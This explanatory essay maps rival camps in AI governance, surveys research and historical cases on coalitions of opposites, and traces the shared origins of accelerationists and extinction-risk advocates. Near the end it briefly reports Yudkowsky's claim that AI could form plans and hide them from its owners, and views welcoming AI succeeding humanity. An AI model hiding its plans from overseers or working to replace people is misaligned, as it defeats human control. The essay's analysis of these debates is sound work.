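# Unexpected agreements between rival camps in AI governance

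## The camps and three kinds of agreement between them

AI governance is the effort to steer artificial intelligence through laws, treaties, company rules and public pressure. People in the field disagree about what the technology is and where it leads, yet camps with little else in common often back the same measure or fight the same bill. On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a nationalist strategist who once advised Donald Trump in the White House, spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Both called for curbs on the AI industry. According to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), Sanders hoped that the American and Chinese presidents would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted curbs on any exchange of chips, technology or knowledge with China, and he wanted Chinese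 nationals out of American laboratories. Neither man asked for what the other proposed, though a government could conceivably attempt both.

How far an overlap like this lets the partners cooperate depends on what they agree on, and we can't see that without knowing who they are.

### Seven camps

Pause advocates believe AI is heading towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work, and fear it would wipe out humanity. They want a law or treaty to halt frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) until developers can show it is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, demanded a complete shutdown in 2023, as Justen recounts in *A guide to the AI tribes*. That year the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that later organised the Pro-Human Assembly, published an open letter calling for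 a pause of at least six months.

Catastrophic-risk reformers share much of the fear but think companies can keep building the technology under binding rules, so they ask for testing, audits and reporting duties. This camp includes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. (Coefficient Giving also funds the journalism centre where Justen works, which he discloses.) The camp has become harder to distinguish from the pause advocates. Amodei called for a global slowdown in September 2026, so The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* lists him under "slow down", although a slowdown is still some way short of a halt.

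Security hawks see AI as a source of national power and fear that China will get ahead. They judge each policy by whether it keeps the United States and its allies in front. House Speaker Mike Johnson reasoned this way in September 2026 when he told CNN that a moratorium or an emergency session to regulate AI would make the United States lose the race to China. Justen doesn't count the hawks as a tribe, because nearly everyone in Washington promises to beat China and they use that promise to support contradictory policies. He is right about the promise, but his own account of chip sales shows that the hawks are a distinct camp. Traditional national security hawks want to deny China advanced chips, while the technology investors around Trump want to sell them widely so that the world depends on American products.

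Those investors are mostly accelerationists. They see AI as a source of abundance, point to the lives that would be lost and the discoveries missed if it were delayed, and regard most regulation as more dangerous than the technology. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, are the usual examples. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) distinguishes "effective accelerationists", who are optimistic about humanity at large, from a "tech right" that also wants American dominance, but the two groups want the same thing on regulation.

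Open-source libertarians have a narrower grievance. They think people should be free to publish, run and alter models, and they oppose AI rules that would restrict this, particularly rules against open weights (the publication of a model's trained parameters). They fear regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, made this argument to the British Parliament when it warned against "a government-protected cartel" resting on speculative claims of risk, as Mehlman and Perault (2024) recount in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*. The firm therefore belongs to two camps, whose positions conflict only when a rule would help the largest developers and hinder free publication.

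AI ethics critics want companies to answer for the harms of AI systems already in use. They object to biased facial recognition and hiring software, mass surveillance, the treatment of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Many of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction from these problems. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, and the AI Now Institute belong to this camp.

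Populists on the left and right both start by asking who holds power. In The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025), Sanders tells an audience at Georgetown University that the struggle over AI is about "who controls it and who benefits from it". In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), Bannon tells an interviewer that the fundamental question is "Who controls the country?" The two wings disagree on the answer. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for moratoriums on data centres and for partial public ownership of AI companies. The right's concerns include jobs, children and religion. Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* describes Senator Josh Hawley's attacks on "transhumanism", by which he means a plan among the technology elite to re-engineer human beings. The right's proposals are less settled.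 According to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, they centre on safeguards such as limits on minors' access to chatbots and are vague about labour.

Other guides divide the field differently. Kate Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, publishes one that lists six factions: Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. The edition of 6 November 2026, Gage (2026), *The AI factions*, also tracks each faction's money through the midterm elections, and her categories suit that purpose. Her AI Safety faction combines pause advocates and reformers. That grouping is too broad for predicting who will accept a given bill, because a reporting law gives reformers much of what they want and pause advocates almost nothing. Her Tech Right likewise combines accelerationists and open-source libertarians, and security hawks have no faction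 of their own. Gage does separate left-wing populists from right-wing ones. This makes sense for counting donations, because only the left-wing group had its own political committees in 2026, but it obscures how similar the two groups' first questions are. Her Pragmatists, who she says shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns, are spread across the seven camps.

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor view AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity. Their view doesn't have a separate camp either. Justen notes that nobody lobbies for it or spends millions promoting it.

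### Premise, measure, opponent

Two camps have a shared premise when they hold the same belief about AI but want opposite policies. Yudkowsky and the accelerationists who look forward to superhuman intelligence both expect machines to surpass us, but he wants to prevent this and they want to speed it up. Yudkowsky's own history shows that the belief does little to determine which policy someone supports. Justen reports that in 1998 Yudkowsky declared that the interim meaning of life was to reach the Singularity (the point at which machine intelligence surpasses ours) as fast as possible.

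A shared measure is a policy that two camps want for different reasons. Reformers and security hawks, for example, both support strict export controls on chips, which ban sales abroad or require a license for them. The hawks want to keep a rival behind, while the reformers worry mainly about where a race might end. Justen observes that in Washington, however, both camps defend the controls as a way to beat China.

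Two camps have a shared opponent when they oppose the same bill or company but want different things in its place. In July 2025, Bannon, Hawley and the Republican senator Rand Paul opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws, as did Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

These differences matter most after a vote. Camps that share only a premise do not vote together. They may take each other's forecasts more seriously than outsiders do, but they lobby against each other before and after the vote.

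Camps that win a shared measure still have to protect it, because a law needs enforcement, money and defence against repeal. If they lose, they can reintroduce the same text. The alliance is vulnerable because the camps support the measure for different reasons. If a hawk concludes that selling chips serves American power better than withholding them, the reformer loses an ally even though her own case hasn't changed.

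Once a coalition has defeated a bill, it has no joint work left, so its members go back to their own proposals and meet again only if the bill returns. This one returned in November 2025, when its supporters tried to write preemption, a federal override of state laws, into the annual defence bill, and the coalition held again. A shared opponent can therefore reunite the same people each time it reappears, but neither fight tested whether they could write a federal law together.

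Judging by their speeches, Sanders and Bannon mostly agree in having a shared opponent. Sanders asked for an immediate pause until scientists establish clear safety rules and for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Bannon, as Texas Public Radio reports, asked for a slower pace, a national regulatory body and a quarantine of American AI from China. They may also agree on a measure. The German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic policy institute, notes in *Making AI—and Making It Work for All* that a group led by Bannon supports mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment. This is a form of licensing (requiring developers to get government permission before training or releasing a model) that some reformers could support and Sanders might accept as a first step.

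These agreements are easy to misclassify. Mehlman and Perault point out that a British parliamentary report on large language models cited both Andreessen Horowitz and the Open Markets Institute, a leading American advocate of tougher antitrust enforcement, because both had warned that big companies would capture the regulator. They conclude that both are "AI regulation skeptics". That seems to me too hasty a description of their policy positions, because the institute exists to get governments to act against concentrated corporate power, while Andreessen Horowitz would like governments to do less.

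### One word, several meanings

Sometimes two camps have agreed only on a word. A pre-election edition of Gage's guide, *AI Factions*, includes a short glossary of terms whose meaning changes with the speaker. The table gives her entries, with her faction names.

| Word | Speaker | What the speaker means |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | AI Safety | Protection against extinction |
| Safety | AI Ethics | Protection against bias and discrimination |
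| Safety | MAGA Populists | Protection of children |
| Safety | Tech Right | Regulatory capture in disguise |
| Democratize AI | Andreessen Horowitz | Open source and deregulation |
| Democratize AI | Mozilla, AI Populists | Public ownership and access |
| Accountability | AI Safety | Evaluations of models |
| Accountability | AI Populists | Antitrust cases and subpoenas |

A bill presented as a way to ensure "accountability" might require companies to evaluate their models before release. That is what reformers mean by the word, but left populists mean subpoenas and breaking up companies. The populists would get very little from the bill, and might not realize this until the committee publishes its draft.

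Gage calls her list a sampling, and it rests on her own judgement. Her claim about "safety" has good support elsewhere. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued in the journal *Science* in July 2023 that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Yudkowsky responded to such widening by guessing that the people who work on bias were trying to stretch any word that described efforts against extinction. Both sides knew that they meant different things by "safety", and they were fighting over its meaning. In Marketplace's *The hidden meanings of the AI industry's favorite words*, the journalist Karen Hao makes another distinction, between an industry that worries about systems behaving in unintended ways and a public that thinks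 of harm to people.

"Democratize" has at least one more sense than Gage lists. The Carnegie Council (2024) distinguishes wider use of AI from wider participation in developing it, and cites Microsoft's plan to build AI into every application as an example of wider use. A company can democratize AI in that sense by selling more of it. Gage's entry is the only source for "accountability", though it fits what the two factions ask for.

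Conversely, camps could want the same clause in a law and fail to notice because they describe the dangers of AI in different terms. Schneier, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, observes that one camp describes them as a matter of safety, another as ethics, another as security and others as economics.

### Three tests of a durable coalition

A coalition is durable if its members still act together after a win, after a loss, and after one of them is offered a separate deal. Few alliances in AI politics are old enough to have faced all three.

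A win removes the threat that brought a coalition's members together, and it often satisfies one of them sooner than the rest. New York is a small example within a single party. Governor Kathy Hochul, a centrist Democrat, joined forces with the progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez, and the state became the first to impose a moratorium on data centres. Hochul's order lasts one year. Gonzalez had argued for three, and Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that she was touring the state in August to press the governor for more.

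A loss tests whether the members will keep risking money and reputation for each other. The opponents of preemption faced a similar test in December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. Bannon denounced the order, which shows that he had not given up, but not that he and the Democrats kept working together.

The separate offer is probably the hardest test, since a member can accept it for a real gain and leave with a clear conscience. Such an offer might work with some unions. Gage reports that the building trades want the construction jobs that data centres bring and resist talk of a moratorium, while the American Federation of Teachers helps to fund a campaign group that opposes candidates friendly to the AI industry. A developer that promised union construction work would give the building trades what they want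 without changing its own plans.

Supporters of rapid AI deployment face the same tests. City Journal's *Building Public Support for Artificial Intelligence* calls for a durable constituency drawn from both parties, and uses polling by Echelon Insights to estimate its size. Two enthusiastic groups make up 30 per cent of the electorate, and adding a third group, centre-left voters who are slightly cool on AI, would bring the total to about 42 per cent. Even on this favourable estimate, accelerationists need partners who do not share their enthusiasm, and each of those partners will want something in return.

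Progressives and libertarians in Congress have long worked together against government surveillance. In August 2026, Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was planning to extend that alliance to AI and the trade in personal data.

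## Coalitions of opposites in earlier technology fights, 1970s to 2022

The surveillance alliance that Casar hopes to extend has lasted more than a decade, longer than most partnerships between opposites in technology politics. Some of the others dissolved after a victory, and some broke up over a single clause in a bill. Political scientists offer two accounts of what keeps unlike groups together, one based on what each partner gains and the other on what each believes.

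### Gains and beliefs

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle went to Washington to review proposed federal rules. He was surprised to find that some companies wanted to keep the costly rules he hoped to remove. His 1983 paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* explained why, using the example of laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support the laws for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close. Regulators are content too, because a simple rule is easy to enforce.

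The two groups support the same measure, but they don't need to like each other or even meet. Yandle expected such arrangements to last because the law benefits both groups for as long as it stands. He wrote that full-scale deregulation would be rare "when the Baptists and the bootleggers vote together". Undoing the bargain would usually take an outside shock, such as a new technology, a shift in population, a change in costs, or research showing voters that a rule costs them more than it gives them. Yandle argued from examples and didn't test the theory statistically. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he called it "perhaps novel but crude".

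Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith started from belief instead. Their Advocacy Coalition Framework explains policy change by following rival coalitions over time. The textbook chapter *Advocacy Coalitions* gives their definition: people in different positions, from officials to researchers, who share a belief system and coordinate their activity to a nontrivial degree over time. The beliefs come in three layers:

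- Deep core beliefs are basic values and views of the world, such as a view of human nature. Hudson, in *deep core beliefs*, quotes a comparison of a change at this level to a religious conversion.
- Policy core beliefs are the basic strategies and positions a person holds within one field of policy.
- Secondary beliefs concern the many practical decisions needed to carry those positions out.

In surveillance policy, whether government is the main threat to liberty is a deep core question, whether spies should need a warrant to read citizens' messages is a policy core question, and how long a phone company must keep its records is a secondary one. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) explain that people face more information than they can process and use these beliefs to filter it. People are also prone to the "devil shift", a tendency to see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they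 are. This makes it risky to work with an old enemy, because one's own supporters already distrust that enemy's motives.

On this account, partners who agree only on practical details should part once they have settled them, though the framework allows for change. The Public Welfare Foundation (2025) describes "coalitions of convenience", which form around one issue without closely shared beliefs and suit quick mobilisation better than long-term work. Citing Weible and Ingold, it adds that some grow into stable advocacy coalitions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a similar arrangement, "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on a result without agreeing on the reasons.

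Yandle's theory implies that different motives needn't threaten an alliance as long as the same rule keeps satisfying both sides. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith consider the difference in motives much more important.

### Do mixed coalitions win?

Most empirical research on mixed coalitions is about whether they get what they want, not how long they last. In *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), Robin Phinney studied advocates for the poor in the years before the 1996 federal welfare reform. Based on a qualitative analysis of that one policy change, she argued that groups with little money compensate by working with unlike partners, because the partners contribute different resources and legislators see their agreement as a sign of broad support. The advocates chose their partners issue by issue.

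Liberal advocates and opponents of abortion both fought the "family cap," a proposal to deny extra benefits to mothers who had another child while on welfare. The liberal advocates objected that it would deepen poverty, while the opponents of abortion feared that it would encourage abortions. The Senate removed a mandatory cap from its bill in September 1995, but the final law left states free to impose one. A detailed study of a single reform can show how such a coalition works, but it can't measure the tactic's average effect or how often it fails.

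In *When Diversity Works* (2019), Wiebke Marie Junk analysed 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain. She compared the mix of interests in each coalition with its success in getting the policy it wanted. More diverse coalitions did significantly better on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but diversity was associated with less success when few were involved. She argues that policymakers worry more about narrow support when many groups are watching, and that outside pressure gives the partners a stronger incentive to overcome their own difficulties. Because she studied only coalitions that had already formed, the results provide little evidence about alliances that never did. She also measured diversity by type of interest, such as business or a campaigning organisation, rather than by distance between left and right.

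Geoffrey Lorenz's *Prioritized Interests* (2017) uses a much larger American sample, covering interest groups' public positions on 4,757 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. Lorenz, who later published the main analysis in *The Journal of Politics*, examined which bills a congressional committee considered, meaning that it revised them or sent them to the full chamber. He measured diversity by counting the distinct industries and causes among a bill's supporters and subtracting the number among its opponents. His statistical model controlled for the policy area, the Congress, the sponsor's party and committee seat, the number of groups on each side and their campaign contributions.

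An increase in coalition diversity from one standard deviation below average to one above was associated with a 9.3 per cent increase in the probability of consideration. The same increase in the net number of supporting organisations was associated with a 10.8 per cent decrease. Contributions had no statistically significant effect at the usual threshold. A coalition of nine software companies would therefore gain little from adding a tenth, but might gain something from adding a nurses' union.

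The effect is small compared with the usual advantages of power in Congress. One extra industry or cause raised the odds of consideration by about 3 per cent, while the odds for a bill from a majority-party member of the relevant committee were roughly twelve times those for a bill from a minority-party member outside it. Both figures are calculated from Lorenz's coefficients. A bill that gets a committee hearing may still not become law, and the model cannot rule out that groups join bills they already expect to move.

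In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz adds that diverse coalitions had more influence when different parties controlled the branches of government, because a bill then needed wider support. He contrasts two Republican bills from 2017. The opponents of the failed health care bill represented a wider range of interests than its supporters did. The tax bill passed with supporters who were fewer but more diverse than its opponents.

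Most American rules come from agencies, which publish a draft, take comments and issue a final text. For *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021), Maraam Dwidar collected comments that organisations had signed together on nearly 350 proposed rules from 2005 to 2015. She used plagiarism-detection software to look for phrases from the comments that reappeared in the final rules. Coalitions that joined different kinds of organisation, such as Sony and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had significantly more influence. Dwidar called the effect sizes "really striking" in an interview with the political scientist Matt Grossmann. Coalitions that joined Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups had no such advantage.

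This result suggests that a coalition may not persuade an agency just because its members are political opposites. Dwidar thinks that organisations of different kinds bring more information to a comment without the divisions that come with partisanship. Her measure has a weakness, since a shared phrase may be legal boilerplate or a quotation from the draft rule. When she removed quotations by hand from one year's comments (about 225), the new scores correlated with the old at about 92 per cent. She also sampled by interest group, so the rules in her study reflect where those groups lobbied, and health policy was the most common topic.

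Her results differ a little from study to study. In *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) examined groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. Working in a coalition did not by itself predict influence on behalf of their most disadvantaged members. Organisational diversity and money did, although money had made no difference in her other rulemaking study. In her later book, which she describes in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners*, she draws on more than 1,700 coalitions and again concludes that only certain kinds succeed systematically.

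Rival groups can work together on a bill without having to support each other's candidates, which is another reason not to read too much into a joint campaign. The Monkey Cage's *Interest Groups and Strange Bedfellows* (2009) reports research by Grossmann and Casey Dominguez, who found that interest groups sort themselves into two party camps at elections but not when they lobby on bills. That flexibility may be shrinking. *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (Grossmann, 2025) discusses work by Jesse Crosson, who finds groups taking positions outside their expertise to keep their party's coalition united.

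The studies give some reason to expect mixed coalitions to win, mostly on crowded issues and mostly when they bring together a mix of industries and causes. The studies don't follow the members after the decision, so we have to look at particular fights to see what happened next.

### Two fights against new government powers

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the parts and listen in. Civil liberties groups, including the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected to building surveillance into private communication. Technology companies expected foreign customers to refuse products with encryption that the American government could unlock. Some conservatives, among them Phyllis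 Schlafly's Eagle Forum, saw the chip as an attempt by Washington to spy on citizens.

In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the Clipper chip's encryption while bypassing the part that gave the government access. Few people wanted to buy the device anyway, and it failed without Congress voting on it.

The fight then moved to export rules that stopped American companies from selling strong encryption abroad. In 1998 John Ashcroft, a conservative Republican senator, and Patrick Leahy, a liberal Democrat, introduced a bill to protect encryption and loosen those rules. A majority of House members sponsored a similar bill in 1999, but it never reached a floor vote. The administration gave way that September and issued much looser rules in January 2000.

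The alliance lost its purpose once the partners had most of what they wanted. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ashcroft, by then attorney general, pressed Congress for the wider surveillance powers of the Patriot Act, and the ACLU became one of his leading opponents. He had sided with the ACLU because he distrusted federal power under Clinton, but that distrust evidently weakened once he held some of that power himself.

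The coalition against the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and its Senate counterpart, the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), was much shorter-lived. The bills would have let the government and copyright owners seek court orders against foreign websites accused of piracy, and early versions would have made internet providers block those sites. Google and other companies feared the cost and liability, civil liberties groups feared censorship, and engineers warned that blocking would damage the system that connects web addresses to computers. The conservative blogger Erick Erickson threatened to back primary challengers against Republicans who supported SOPA.

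On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia closed its English edition for a day, Reddit went offline and Google covered its logo with a black bar. More than a dozen senators withdrew their support. Two days later Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, postponed a vote he had scheduled for 24 January. Lamar Smith, the sponsor of the House bill, also set it aside, and neither bill returned.

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, and Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman, had proposed a narrower bill against piracy, but it never became law. In April 2012 the House passed CISPA, a bill on sharing information about cyber threats, by 248 votes to 168. Facebook, which had opposed SOPA, supported CISPA, while the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed it as a threat to privacy. Net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, later divided many of the same progressives and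 conservatives. They had shared an opponent in January 2012 but still disagreed about how to govern the internet.

### Four attempts to pass a law

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the system in 1975. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas, outside the board's control, charged much less for comparable journeys. Kennedy and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader supported deregulation because they wanted cheaper fares, while the American Conservative Union supported it because it wanted the government to stop setting prices. Most large airlines and the unions opposed deregulation, though United eventually came to support it.

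President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to chair the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1977, and Kahn began to loosen its rules before Congress acted. The Senate passed the Airline Deregulation Act by 83 votes to 9 in April 1978, and the House passed its version by 363 to 8 in September. Carter signed the law on 24 October, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

Yandle lists different causes: rising energy prices, population shifts, new aircraft, changes in how airlines used their equipment, and published research on the effects of regulation. He also credits Kahn with making a difference. On this account, economic change had already made deregulation easier to achieve when the coalition pushed for it. Much of the coalition stayed together and turned next to trucking and railways, which Congress deregulated in 1980. The partners separated when the Reagan administration wanted to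 relax health, safety and environmental rules, which Nader defended.

The campaign against human cloning also began with a large majority when the House voted 265 to 162 on 31 July 2001 to ban the cloning of human embryos, whether to produce a child or for research. Opponents of abortion supported the ban because research would destroy embryos. On the left, the activist Jeremy Rifkin feared a commercial market in human life and a new eugenics. Judy Norsigian, a co-author of the women's health book *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, worried about the risks to women who would supply the eggs.

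Nearly everyone in Congress opposed cloning to produce a child, so supporters of medical research offered a ban on that alone. Religious conservatives could not accept it because it would still let researchers create and destroy embryos. The left-wing critics were divided, and some wanted only a moratorium on research cloning. The House passed a full ban again on 27 February 2003, by 241 votes to 155, but neither version became law. In November 2004 some feminist critics joined religious conservatives in opposing Proposition 71, a California measure to fund stem cell research, which voters approved with 59 per cent of the vote. By then the main dispute had shifted from cloning to embryonic stem cells, and it divided people along the same lines as abortion.

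An international attempt failed in much the same way. France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. The United States and many Catholic countries also opposed reproductive cloning, but they held out for a ban on all human cloning. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, to adopt a nonbinding declaration against all human cloning that was incompatible with human dignity. No treaty resulted, even on reproductive cloning.

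Support for the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill introduced in October 2021 by the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, also broke down over the bill's scope. The bill would have stopped the largest platforms from unfairly favouring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them. Klobuchar wanted to restore competition. Republicans such as Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley shared that aim but also accused the platforms of censoring conservatives. Cruz hoped the bill would protect businesses that platforms penalised for the content they carried.

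The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the American Innovation and Choice Online Act by 16 votes to 6 on 20 January 2022. In June four Democratic senators asked Amy Klobuchar, the bill's sponsor, to add language ensuring that platforms could still remove harmful content. That change would have removed a reason for some Republicans to vote for the bill. Technology companies lobbied hard against it, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, never brought it to the floor, and it expired when that Congress ended in January 2023. The bipartisan alliance behind the bill did achieve a smaller change in December 2022, when Congress raised filing fees on large mergers and strengthened the position of state attorneys general in antitrust cases. Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley reintroduced the main bill in 2023.

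The coalition against surveillance held together after an early defeat. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Justin Amash, a libertarian Republican, and John Conyers, a liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment to cut off money for bulk collection. Libertarians objected mainly to the reach of the state, while progressives remembered how the government had watched civil rights leaders and, after 2001, Muslims. Leaders of both parties opposed the amendment. On 24 July the House rejected it 217 to 205, with 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats in favour.

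Many of the same members then supported the USA FREEDOM Act, which would end bulk collection and leave the records with the phone companies. In May 2014 House leaders weakened the text in negotiations with the administration. This separate deal divided the coalition. Conyers accepted it, but Amash voted against a bill he had sponsored, and several civil liberties groups withdrew their support. The House passed the bill 303 to 121, but the Senate blocked it that November.

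The law finally passed the House by 338 votes to 88 on 13 May 2015 and the Senate by 67 to 32 on 2 June. A federal appeals court had just ruled that bulk collection was unlawful, and the legal authority for it had expired the day before the Senate voted. Amash, Rand Paul and Bernie Sanders voted no because they thought the reform was too weak.

They and their former partners still worked together at times. In May 2020 a proposal by Wyden and the Republican Steve Daines to require warrants for internet browsing records won 59 votes in the Senate, one short of the 60 it needed. In April 2024 a proposal to require agents to get a warrant before searching Americans' messages in a foreign intelligence database failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie.

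### Blocking and building

The table sets the six coalitions side by side. The years are approximate, since few of these alliances had a formal beginning or end.

| Coalition | To block or to build | Outcome | Years together | Cause of its end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Block | Clipper failed; export rules loosened | 1993–2000 | Victory, then new security politics after 2001 |
| SOPA and PIPA | Block | Both bills withdrawn | 2011–2012 | Victory; members split over later bills |
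| Airline deregulation | Build | Law passed in 1978 | 1975–1980 | Victory; members split over safety rules |
| Human cloning | Build | Two House votes won, no federal law | 2001–2005 | Dispute over research and embryos |
| Platform antitrust | Build | Passed committee, no Senate floor vote | 2021–2022, then a new attempt | Dispute over content moderation; end of that Congress |
| Surveillance | Build | Lost in 2013, partial win in 2015 | 2013 to at least 2024 | Had not ended |

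Both blocking coalitions got what they wanted. Of the four that needed a new law, one succeeded fully, one won part of its programme after a defeat, and two failed to pass their main bill. The same pattern would appear if coalitions had no influence at all, so it doesn't show that opposites are better at stopping laws than passing them. Most bills die in Congress whoever opposes them, and as Lorenz notes in his LegBranch article, the status quo is easier to defend when all legislation is harder to pass.

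The choice of cases also weakens the comparison. People remember SOPA because the protest worked. In September 2001 more than 150 organisations from left and right jointly urged Congress not to sacrifice civil liberties in its response to the attacks. The Patriot Act passed the following month by 357 votes to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate, and lists of unlikely alliances seldom include that coalition. Adding it changes the success rate of blocking coalitions from two out of two to two out of three. The labels are debatable too, since the Amash-Conyers amendment could be described as an attempt to block a surveillance programme. A proper test would start from every bill that both left and right opposed, including the forgotten ones, and follow the groups for years afterwards. Lorenz's records of positions could supply the starting list.

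There is even less evidence that blocking coalitions are shorter-lived. The encryption alliance lasted about seven years, longer than the cloning campaign, because the government kept returning with new proposals. Surveillance reformers have had a similar reason to regroup, because many surveillance powers expire and Congress has to vote every few years on whether to renew them.

How the partners' reasons affected the bill's text seems to have mattered more. Kennedy and the American Conservative Union had very different views of government but could accept the same law, including the abolition of the board. In the cloning and antitrust fights, the partners' reasons led them to want different clauses. A feminist worried about egg donation could consider a moratorium on research, while someone who believed an embryo was a person could not. Klobuchar's Democratic colleagues wanted to protect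 content moderation, and some of her Republican supporters wanted to restrain it. These disagreements existed from the start but did the most damage when someone proposed an amendment.

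## Accelerationists and extinction-risk advocates: a shared belief in superintelligence

Accelerationists and pause advocates both believe in superintelligence and draw on ideas from the same small community, but they have no bill in common. The cloning and antitrust coalitions, by contrast, each united behind a bill but split over their beliefs.

### One community, two conclusions

In the 1990s a group called the Extropians ran an email list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Subscribers discussed freezing the dead, copying minds into computers, digital money and machines smarter than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom all wrote to the list. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the case for AI risk to a wide audience.

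In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring smarter-than-human AI about sooner. He assumed at first that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. Within a few years he had come to think instead that intelligence makes a system better at reaching its goals, whatever they are, so a brilliant machine with the wrong goals would be worse than a stupid one. The institute turned to making AI safe, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

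The two sides also shared funders. The investor Peter Thiel gave to the Singularity Institute and in 2006 helped launch its Singularity Summit with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of the Singularity. Around the 2010 summit Thiel met Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and his fund became an early investor in their company, DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for research on AI risk and invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute and co-founded OpenAI. Such donors were funding both the warnings about superintelligence and the race to build it, which they could defend by arguing that careful people should build it first.

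The open quarrel began in 2022, when pseudonymous Twitter accounts, including @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, started promoting "effective accelerationism". They chose the name to mock effective altruism, the charitable movement whose donors fund much of the work on AI risk. *Forbes* later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. ChatGPT and the 2023 pause letter then brought the argument to a much larger audience.

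In October, Andreessen (2023) published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which became the accelerationists' best-known text. He wrote that humanity was "poised for an intelligence takeoff" and that letting people die by holding back AI that could have saved them was a form of murder. He listed "existential risk" first among the names used for a long campaign "against technology and against life". His closing list of "patron saints" includes the two Twitter accounts and Kurzweil, a former board member of Yudkowsky's institute. Fortune (2023) described the manifesto as mainly a political and economic tract defending growth and libertarian capitalism. That seems fair, and it helps explain why so little of the manifesto deals with how to control AI.

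### Where the two sides part

Besides expecting superintelligence, both camps think that AI can speed up its own development and that the benefits will be enormous if it goes well. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that a superintelligence with the right goals could cure diseases, so he has to accept that a halt would mean going without such benefits.

The two camps disagree, first, about how hard AI is to control. Andreessen's manifesto declares that people "will always be the masters of technology". In an essay his firm, a16z, published in June 2023, he had described AI as a computer program that people own and control like any other. He infers this from past tools. Yudkowsky replies that no past tool could form plans and hide them from its owner, and the manifesto has no answer to that beyond its declaration. Some people who build AI have since moved towards Yudkowsky's view on this question, including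 OpenAI's chief scientist, who calls modern AI "grown more than designed" in Business Today's *No one is prepared for the consequences*.

The camps also disagree about whether it would be a loss if machines replaced us. Andreessen presents technology as serving humanity, but some of his allies go further. The notes that launched effective accelerationism in 2022 disclaimed any special loyalty to biological intelligence. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them. Yudkowsky thinks a successor might have nothing that we would recognise as valuable, not even conscious experience.

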